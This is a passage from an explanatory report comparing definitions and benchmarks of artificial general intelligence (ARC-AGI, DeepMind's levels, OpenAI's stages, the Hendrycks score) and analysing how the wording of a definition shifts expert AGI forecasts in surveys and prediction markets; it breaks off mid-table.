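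To put the definition into practice, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which one rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge close to what humans are born with, so a large store of facts should give little advantage.

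The benchmark is an imperfect stand-in for the definition, because it counts correct answers without measuring how much relevant training a system had beforehand. AI models struggled with ARC-AGI-1 for several years, but according to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models now get almost everything right. *PotARCin* examines whether a system that produces the right grid has learned the rule well enough to use it in closely related cases. Cost is another complication, because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

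ARC-AGI-2 was a harder set of puzzles of the same kind. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the set's private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares AGI definitions and proposes a way to judge claims about AGI. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small, interactive, game-like environments. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions and must discover what the actions do, what it controls and how to win.

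The new format brought the score closer to Chollet's definition, since it counts the actions a system takes while learning and playing. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for each completed level is the square of a ratio:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human baseline comes from people who played the same level. If the baseline is 10 actions and a system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 25%. The maximum score for a level is 115%, which by this formula requires about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

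Squaring makes the scores easy to misread. If all levels counted equally, a system that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people would score 25%, and so would one that matched people on a quarter of the levels and failed the rest. Only the first is a general learner, though a slow one. A system can also compute for any length of time between actions without lowering its score, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a system needs, which was Chollet's main concern, but not how much computing power.

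*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisers, describes every version of ARC-AGI as "easy for humans, hard for AI". This makes the tests better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. A system that fails puzzles most people can solve clearly lacks something, but no score counts as AGI. When systems mastered the first version, the organisers made harder ones. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra earned well over half the available credit on ARC-AGI-3, with the exact share depending on the harness, the software around the model during a test.

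One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This is an objection to the benchmark rather than to Chollet's definition, which covers a wide scope of tasks. But people quote the benchmark's scores far more often than the definition, and nobody can calculate a commercial model's intelligence under that definition without knowing what its developer trained it on.

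### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which rates systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with human-level performance "for a given task", and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a critique that reviews many definitions, quotes this one. It compares the scheme to the standard levels of driving automation, which grade cars in a series of steps instead of classing them as self-driving or not.

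| Level | Name | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | About that of an unskilled adult, or somewhat better |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Levels 2 and above compare a system with skilled adults, whereas OpenAI's charter does not specify which humans a system must outperform. Level 2 is also a lower bar than the charter's, since a system needs only to match the median skilled adult.

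A system gets one label for performance and another for generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a Virtuoso in performance but narrow in generality. In the version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a general system must handle a wide range of "non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. Learning new skills, Chollet's concern, is therefore one kind of task among many in the scheme, and physical work is not included.

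Morris and colleagues judged systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, whereas Nadella's test of 10% economic growth depends entirely on deployment. Morris and colleagues also put autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from AI that people use as a tool to AI that acts as an agent. A system could be an Expert in ability while its users allow it only to give advice. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" combines what a system can do with what its users let it do.

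The researchers placed the chatbots of 2023 at level 1, "Emerging AGI", and said no general system had reached a higher level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, reports the same rating for systems of around 2024. Even the lowest rating for a general system contains the word AGI, so a company could truthfully have said in 2023 that it had built a kind of AGI. A rating is more informative than a yes or no, but only if whoever quotes it includes the level.

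A general system must reach the percentile for a given level on most tasks, so rating a system of 2026 requires a list of tasks and a meaning for "most". Suppose an examiner picks 100 tasks and takes "most" to mean more than half. A system that performs at the 99th percentile on 52 tasks and can't do the other 48 at all would be rated a Virtuoso, or level 4. A system that performs at the 49th percentile on all 100 would stay at level 1, although most employers would probably find it more useful.

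Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme grades performance in six steps but classes a system's breadth only as narrow or general. In the example above, a system that reaches the required level on 3 tasks and one that reaches it on 49 would both be narrow, and reaching it on two more tasks would make the second one general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose several grades of generality instead. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare the two scales in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of methods for evaluating agents. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* addresses the same problem by adding a "broad" column between narrow and general.

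The objection is fair, and it matters most for the systems people argue about, which are neither narrow nor fully general. But grading breadth would still require a way to count tasks. Proofreading an email and proofreading a contract might count as one task or two, and a developer could make a system look broader by splitting its best subject into more tasks.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale of its own. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes its five levels:

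| Level | Type of system | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an entire organisation |

Each level on this scale is defined by a role that a system can fill. Only level 2 mentions a comparison group, and none of the published descriptions includes a test or a success rate, so it isn't clear how often an agent may fail or how much an innovator must contribute to an invention. How hard level 5 is to reach depends heavily on the organisation, since a two-person bookkeeping firm is much easier to replace than a hospital. The scale has no explicit exclusions, although a system without a body could do the work of the bookkeepers but not that of the hospital.

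AGI is not one of the five levels. Goldman asks whether it would come at level 5, at level 4 or at some later level that OpenAI had not listed. At the time, OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, and so cut Microsoft off from later technology. If the scale had included an AGI stage, Microsoft and everyone else could have held the board to it. Instead, OpenAI could report steady progress without saying how close it was to the point where its obligations changed.

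OpenAI's executives told employees that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. DeepMind's researchers also placed the chatbots of that period at their first level for general systems, but the two scales differ at higher levels. A mediocre agent that books travel and pays invoices might be at level 3 on OpenAI's scale and level 1 on DeepMind's. By 2026, OpenAI was selling its agent platform, Frontier, so it could reasonably claim level 3. The scale doesn't contain the standards needed to judge how much further the company had got.

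### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to supply the missing standards. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current methods. The paper defines AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. A system must therefore handle a wide range of cognitive tasks and do them well.

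Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of abilities where people who did well on one tended to do well on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten broad domains, gave each a maximum of 10 points and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. An AI system that scores 100 in total counts as AGI.

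| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 had about two years earlier, but no higher in long-term memory storage. The tests for that domain check whether a system can recall, for example, the name of someone it met yesterday or a format the user taught it earlier in the week. GPT-5 could keep track of a long document during a conversation but could not retain new experiences afterwards. In August 2026, the project's website, the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI*, still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.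 Hendrycks and colleagues encourage people to grade systems themselves, but have not given their own assessment of later models.

The definition's "well-educated adult" is a more demanding standard than the phrase suggests. The paper equates a score of 100% with a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, rather than someone with a college degree. Many graduates could not do all of what the tests require, such as solving the calculus problems, remembering the art history and keeping a steady musical beat. A large share of well-educated adults would therefore score below 100% and, by the letter of the definition, lack general intelligence.

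Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They also leave out economic value. They argue that the reported $100 billion profit test wrongly equates AGI with commercial success, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could score 100 on their tests and still not meet the charter's definition, which covers physical work. The tests also don't cover the specialist knowledge that makes lawyers and engineers expensive, so a system could get full marks without it.

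### What a zero should cost

When scores are averaged, success in one domain can make up for failure in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth still scores 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

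Other ways to combine the scores penalize weak domains much more heavily. The minimum is the score of the weakest domain. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. In this table, each domain has a score out of 100.

| Profile | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 in every domain | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-5's published scores | 57 | 0 | 0 |
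| 100 in nine domains, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 in nine domains, 10 in one | 91 | 79 | 10 |

The last two rows show how sensitive the geometric mean is to scores near zero. Raising the weakest score from 0 to 10 adds 1 point to the average and 79 points to the geometric mean.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and that averages conceal weak domains. He uses a formula with an adjustable exponent, *p*, which gives the ordinary average at *p* = 1, the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even further, at *p* = −1. His measure is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 58% and 27% under the ordinary average. The 58% comes from an earlier total for GPT-5, which was one point higher than the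 later one.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. One of its scores is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero, but he replaces every zero with a floor of a millionth of full marks. The result depends largely on the floor he chooses. It would be about 39% with a floor of 1% of full marks, and about 4% with a floor of a millionth of a millionth. His main measure is much less sensitive to this choice, because the floor has a large effect only when *p* is close to zero. Without a floor, GPT-5's score on that measure would fall only from 24% to about 22%.

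Fourati also notes that 24% is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different score. His stronger argument is that abilities depend on each other. Someone who can't retain anything new will struggle with a project that lasts months, however good they are at mathematics.

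*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter in a different way. It scores a system on each family of abilities, such as memory or tool use, by its worst result across several sets of tests, and each level requires a minimum score in every family. At the level it labels AGI, a system must also keep improving itself without help, which none of the other definitions here requires. A system could therefore match an educated adult in everything else and still miss the label.

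Neither the average nor the geometric mean handles a zero convincingly. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to retain new experiences, but few people would say that their general intelligence is zero, as the geometric mean implies. Someone who hired an assistant with the same condition would not describe the loss as 10%, as the average implies. If the result has to be yes or no, a minimum for each domain seems the most sensible rule, although someone would still have to choose the minimums. It prevents great mathematical ability from making up for missing memory, without making the whole result depend on the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1.

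### DeepMind's cognitive framework of 2026

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published another framework, which gives no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Shane Legg, says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare systems with people carefully enough.

The framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Unlike *Levels of AGI*, the framework includes some physical abilities, listing control of a body or robot under generation. It covers touch and smell only briefly.

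Burnell and colleagues propose evaluating a system in three steps. Examiners first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms in each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile.

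The paper describes a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, and if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in eleven. A system with this profile would therefore be more evenly capable than most people, even if it was only slightly above the median in everything.

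Burnell and colleagues have published profiles of three hypothetical systems, but none of a real one. They consider existing benchmarks insufficient, especially for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to create the missing tests. Until those tests exist, researchers can't use the framework to tell whether a current model is above the human median in all ten faculties.

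Burnell and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on external aids. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools where possible. Hendrycks and colleagues regard many such aids as "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. Suppose a model saves notes to a file and reads them the next day. A test of the whole system could give it credit for remembering if it finds the right note. An examiner who follows Hendrycks and colleagues might still give it zero for long-term storage, because the model itself has learned nothing. That decision could change the total by ten points, and Fourati's measure by more.

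There are good reasons for both positions. People buy and use whole systems, and the parts may be impossible to separate. But Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach can make a model seem more intelligent when only the harness has improved, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also point out that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once the system can look up the answers.

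### Does every definition depend on a choice of tasks?

All of these schemes depend on someone choosing the tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no definition can avoid this. He writes the claim that a system *A* is AGI as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *T* is the set of tasks, *μ* is how likely each task is to come up, *Π* is the scoring method and *B* is the budget of time, computing power and other resources. He considers an AGI claim that doesn't specify these to be undefined rather than false.

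Majumdar lists nine requirements for AGI, including breadth, the ability to transfer what it learns to new tasks, and sound estimates of its own chances of success. Most of his argument uses breadth. A system is broad if it reaches the pass mark with probability at least 1 − *δ* on a task drawn at random according to *μ*, where *δ* is the maximum allowed failure rate.

The choice of *μ* can determine whether a system counts as broad. Suppose a system passes 98% of programming tasks and 60% of tasks in medical advice, and the definition tolerates 10% failures. If nine tasks in ten are programming, the system passes 94.2% overall and counts as broad. If the two kinds are equally common, the same system passes 79% and does not count as broad.

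Majumdar's own proof is less persuasive than this example. He compares a world that contains only a task the system does well with a world that contains only a task it does badly. Nobody would call a system general because it could do the only task in existence. He also doesn't check that the system would meet all nine requirements in the first world, including those on transfer and tool use. The conclusion still holds, because realistic mixtures of tasks can also change the result.

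He also claims that "arbitrarily small perturbations" of the distribution can cost a system its AGI status, but his theorem doesn't establish this. In the proof, he increases the share of a task that the system fails, and the proof works only if the added share is greater than *δ*. If the definition tolerates 5% failures and the system currently has none, the failing task must make up more than 5% of all tasks. A system that already fails a share *f* loses its status when the added share exceeds (*δ* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). That amount can be tiny only if the system was already close to the cutoff, and the same is true of any definition with a cutoff.

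The larger claim, that no definition can be independent of the distribution of tasks, is also too strong. A definition can require a system to pass every task in the set, regardless of how common each one is. Majumdar acknowledges that such worst-case definitions are "formally well-defined", but rejects them because they are usually impossible to satisfy for a rich set of tasks, and because adding one very hard task can change whether a system qualifies. These are good practical objections to so strict a definition, but they don't show that it is incoherent.

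Hendrycks and colleagues use a definition of this kind. They reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, which requires a system to solve all the tasks, so the same systems would qualify under any set of positive weights. The equal weights affect only partial scores, such as GPT-5's 57%. The definition still depends on the choice of tasks, since adding cooking or removing music could change which systems reach 100%. Majumdar's argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a definition needs a set of tasks but not a distribution over them.

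He also argues that nobody can reliably certify AGI, and that a system can't certify itself. His argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can inspect the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. An examiner's job is easier, because with a finite list of tasks and a time limit on each, they can run the system on all of them, or on a random sample if the list is too long. A sample of 100 tasks would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one task of a kind that made up 6% of the list. The result would be an estimate with a margin of error, as most measurements of complex machines are.

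Majumdar's four terms are more useful as a checklist than as a proof that AGI is impossible to define. ARC-AGI-3 specifies its tasks and scoring exactly, and it limits actions but not computation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tasks in detail but leave some of the grading to judgement. *Levels of AGI* specifies the percentiles but leaves the tasks to whoever applies it, so two honest examiners could put the same model on different levels. OpenAI's five stages specify almost nothing, and its charter specifies little more.

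## 2023 to 2026: How the wording of a definition moves forecasts

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on what the forecaster means by it. AI Impacts measured this effect by accident when it surveyed AI researchers, using two wordings to ask when machines will be able to do all human work. In 2023, one wording produced a forecast of 2047 and the other 2116. That 69-year gap is much larger than the 19 years by which answers to the first wording have moved since 2016.

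### One survey, two questions

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They found 18,459 working email addresses for people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the subject, and they paid participants $50. Most respondents saw only some of the questions.

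One question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives once machines working without human help "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned the "full automation of labor", when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". In both cases Grace and colleagues told people to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

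| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do better and more cheaply | Every task | Every occupation |
| What came just before or with the question | An instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption | Questions about particular occupations |
| People who answered | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

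The dates in the last two rows come from an averaged curve and are not the answers of a typical respondent. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 10% or 50%.

Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chances for a fixed set of future years. Both groups were given the same definition of HLMI, but the first put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

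### Why the answers are 69 years apart

Full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better than workers can also do the tasks that make up any job. Yet the forecasts put full automation later. Grace and colleagues call this result surprising and write that they do not know what explains it. They suggest several possible causes, which they can partly test with their data.

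Perhaps respondents don't regard an occupation as the sum of its tasks. A surgeon also decides what to do next, coordinates other people and is responsible for the outcome. Deciding and coordinating are strictly tasks too, but "every task" may not bring them to mind. The survey's examples of tasks included folding laundry, transcribing speech and playing Atari games, while its examples of occupations included surgeons and AI researchers. Someone who has short exercises in mind will give an earlier date than someone thinking of a whole career.

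There is only weak evidence for another possible explanation, that respondents thought of physical work only when asked about occupations. When Grace and colleagues asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Respondents also expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, so manual skill can hardly explain the 93-year wait they forecast for occupations.

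Question order is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of lorry drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they answered. Respondents asked about HLMI had no such prompt in that block of questions. The later date could still be right, because someone who has just searched for a counterexample may take the words "every" and "all" more seriously.

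Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their answers about full automation could also reflect fear of a war or a collapse of research. That fear alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two forecasts. The HLMI curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is at roughly 30% in 2037, when the full-automation curve is at 10%. For disruption alone to cut 30% to 10%, respondents would have had to see a two-in-three chance of a disaster that stopped progress within 14 years.

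People may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, contains the same mistake. It says the full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models wrote most of the review's prose and the researchers checked it. If the error survived that process, some respondents to a long online survey probably made it too.

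Inattention explains less of the gap between the two questions. Grace and colleagues removed answers from 196 people, about 7% of the sample, who gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for the chance that something will have happened by a given year. Careless answers add noise to both questions, and there is no obvious reason why noise should make the forecasts for one of them decades later.

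Averaging can enlarge a difference of opinion, whatever caused it. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so each such answer holds the average down indefinitely. Suppose 10% of respondents say full automation will never come, and the rest give it a 3% chance in each remaining year. The average reaches 50% after about 27 years. If 40% say "never", it takes about 59 years, even though the other respondents' forecasts are the same. But the wait for a 10% chance rises only from about four years to six in this example. In the survey, that wait rose from 4 years to 14, so a larger share of "never" answers can't be the whole explanation.

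In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, from October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues keep only three of the suggested causes: question order, the instruction about disruption, and a looser connection between tasks and occupations than the researchers had assumed. They also estimated a date in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and extending that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is some support for the earlier date, but reaching human level in speech recognition or planning is a much smaller achievement than being able to do every job.

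Question order and confusion of full automation with adoption seem the most plausible causes. An experiment could separate them by asking some people to name the hardest task they can think of before asking them about HLMI, and by asking others to explain in their own words what full automation means. Repeating the survey can't distinguish between these causes, because each wave has used nearly the same wording.

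### The wave of December 2024

AI Impacts has found the gap in four surveys. In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put full automation more than a century away. AI Impacts collected the most recent answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap in years |
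|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures in the last row come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a summary by the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It warned that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, so they predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

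Fourteen months of progress moved the HLMI date by five years, while switching from tasks to occupations in the same survey moves it by 56. A newspaper that reports "researchers now expect human-level AI by 2042" is accurate if it gives the definition, as is one that reports 2098 with its definition, but newspapers rarely choose the later date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, which reanalyses the 2023 answers, finds that the HLMI figures have been reported far more widely than those for full automation. It argues that publishing two separate results left room for selective interpretation, and combines them into a single estimate. This makes selective quotation harder, but the combined figure is not a forecast of either event.

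### The last tenth of the work

The threshold matters as much as the unit. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences about the share of human tasks that machines could feasibly automate. The survey counted all tasks that people are currently paid to do, so its measure is similar to the charter's "economically valuable work".

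| Share of paid tasks | Median forecast in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | Already feasible |
| 40% | In 5 years (2023) |
| 60% | In 10 years (2028) |
| 90% | Even chance in 25 years (2043) |
| 99% | Even chance in 50 years (2068) |

The respondents expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Their forecasts put the charter's threshold in about 2026 if "most" means more than half, which is the natural reading, but the date could be 2043 or 2068 if it means nearly all. The same people gave all of these answers, so differences in optimism about AI don't explain the roughly 40 years between the first date and the last.

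This also helps explain why the word "every" in the AI Impacts questions makes the forecast dates so much later. A single task or occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date, however small its share of the economy.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 means

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about a much more precise definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform", measured against human performance in 2025, and must cost no more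 than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition specifies most of what the charter leaves open, including the comparison group, the threshold and a base year. It is very demanding in one respect, since a system that beat nine in ten professionals in every desk job except patent law would not qualify. In other respects it is easier to meet than HLMI, because physical tasks don't count and a system can cost three times as much as a worker, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper. Forecasters therefore can't assume that either milestone must come first.

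Even the institute uses more than one wording. A footnote to the same article describes the milestone as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version raises the standard of comparison from the 90th percentile to the best human performance, drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation and does not mention cost.

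The panel's headline date of 2050 is conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute first asked how likely that was, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked in what year it would happen if it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the one case in five in which the panel never agrees. Including it gives a different picture:

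| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 on these figures, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. But it suggests that someone who reads the headline as "experts think there is an even chance of AGI by 2050" has the date about seven years too early.

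The panel is also predicting its own future opinion. A company could have a qualifying system for a year before releasing it, and the panel might take longer still to be convinced. An impressive demonstration could also convince members too early. Reports of the AGI forecast should therefore make clear that it predicts the panel's opinion, as the institute has done for a different finding, about rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported that finding as a plain probability, and now reports the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose that scenario. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* welcomes the change.

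Using a vote makes sense because nobody can easily test a system against the 90th percentile in every desk job, but a panel can be polled. Where a direct measurement exists, forecasters can quickly find out how well they did. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, on METR's measure, was 3.4 hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left. A comparable check on the 2050 date won't be possible for a long time.

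Forecasts look very different under a loose definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small and the respondents differ from the institute's panel, so the wording can't account for the whole difference. But the definition sets no minimum range of tasks, and a researcher could reasonably answer yes based on models already on sale.

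### Written rules, and markets on what a company will say

Forecasting websites write resolution criteria so that someone can eventually judge whether a predicted event has happened. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They note that the site's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. Something narrow enough to verify is usually easier to achieve than general intelligence, so these sites tend to give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions.

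Metaculus has separate criteria for weaker and stronger forms of AGI, and some include a robotics threshold. The review gives 2033 without saying which form the date refers to, and a footnote about both forms suggests a date nearer 2030. To compare either date with the surveys, a reader would need to know whether the system must be able to handle physical objects.

If a question requires a system to pass four tests, and it has an independent 80% chance of passing each one by 2030, its chance of passing all four is only 41%. If some tests are harder than others, the forecast depends mainly on the hardest, which may have little to do with general intelligence. A requirement that looked ambitious when someone wrote it could also soon exclude almost no systems. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. And if a test refers to a contest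 that later closes, a system might be unable to meet the criteria, however capable it is.

Some questions avoid testing by asking whether a company will announce AGI. The chance of an announcement can differ from the chance that the company has built AGI. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of building AGI by some date, an 80% chance of announcing it if it succeeds, and a 30% chance of announcing it if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 35%. A well-informed betting market would trade at 35%, and more than three-quarters of that price would come from the possibility of a false claim.

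The rules for such a market have to specify who can speak for the company and what wording counts as an announcement. When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, his statement could have counted under a rule that accepted any public claim by a senior executive, but might not have under one that required a formal statement naming a particular system as AGI. Neither result would depend on what the system could do. Traders with a stake in AI companies might also try to move the price for publicity, which Sarma and colleagues consider easiest in long-term markets with few participants.

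### What two dates need in common

Sarma and colleagues list eight things that forecasters and companies mean by AGI or use as the target of a forecast:

- doing most economically valuable work;
- HLMI;
- matching or beating the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
- matching a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities;
- pursuing complex goals independently;
- automating nearly all AI research;
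- carrying out scientific research at expert level;
- changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

They also distinguish capability from adoption and from measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, the gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began adopting it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

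Besides confusing feasibility with deployment, the review wrongly describes the HLMI of the AI Impacts surveys as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It sets a much easier milestone, because the AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader who relied on the review would think the 2047 date referred to the easier milestone.

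Better definitions would not produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who use the same definition and the same data still reach very different conclusions. They also point out that no forecast of AGI has yet come true or failed in a way that would show which methods work. Clear definitions would at least show which disagreements are about AI. The two best-known recent dates, for example, differ in almost every respect:

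| | AI Impacts, HLMI | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
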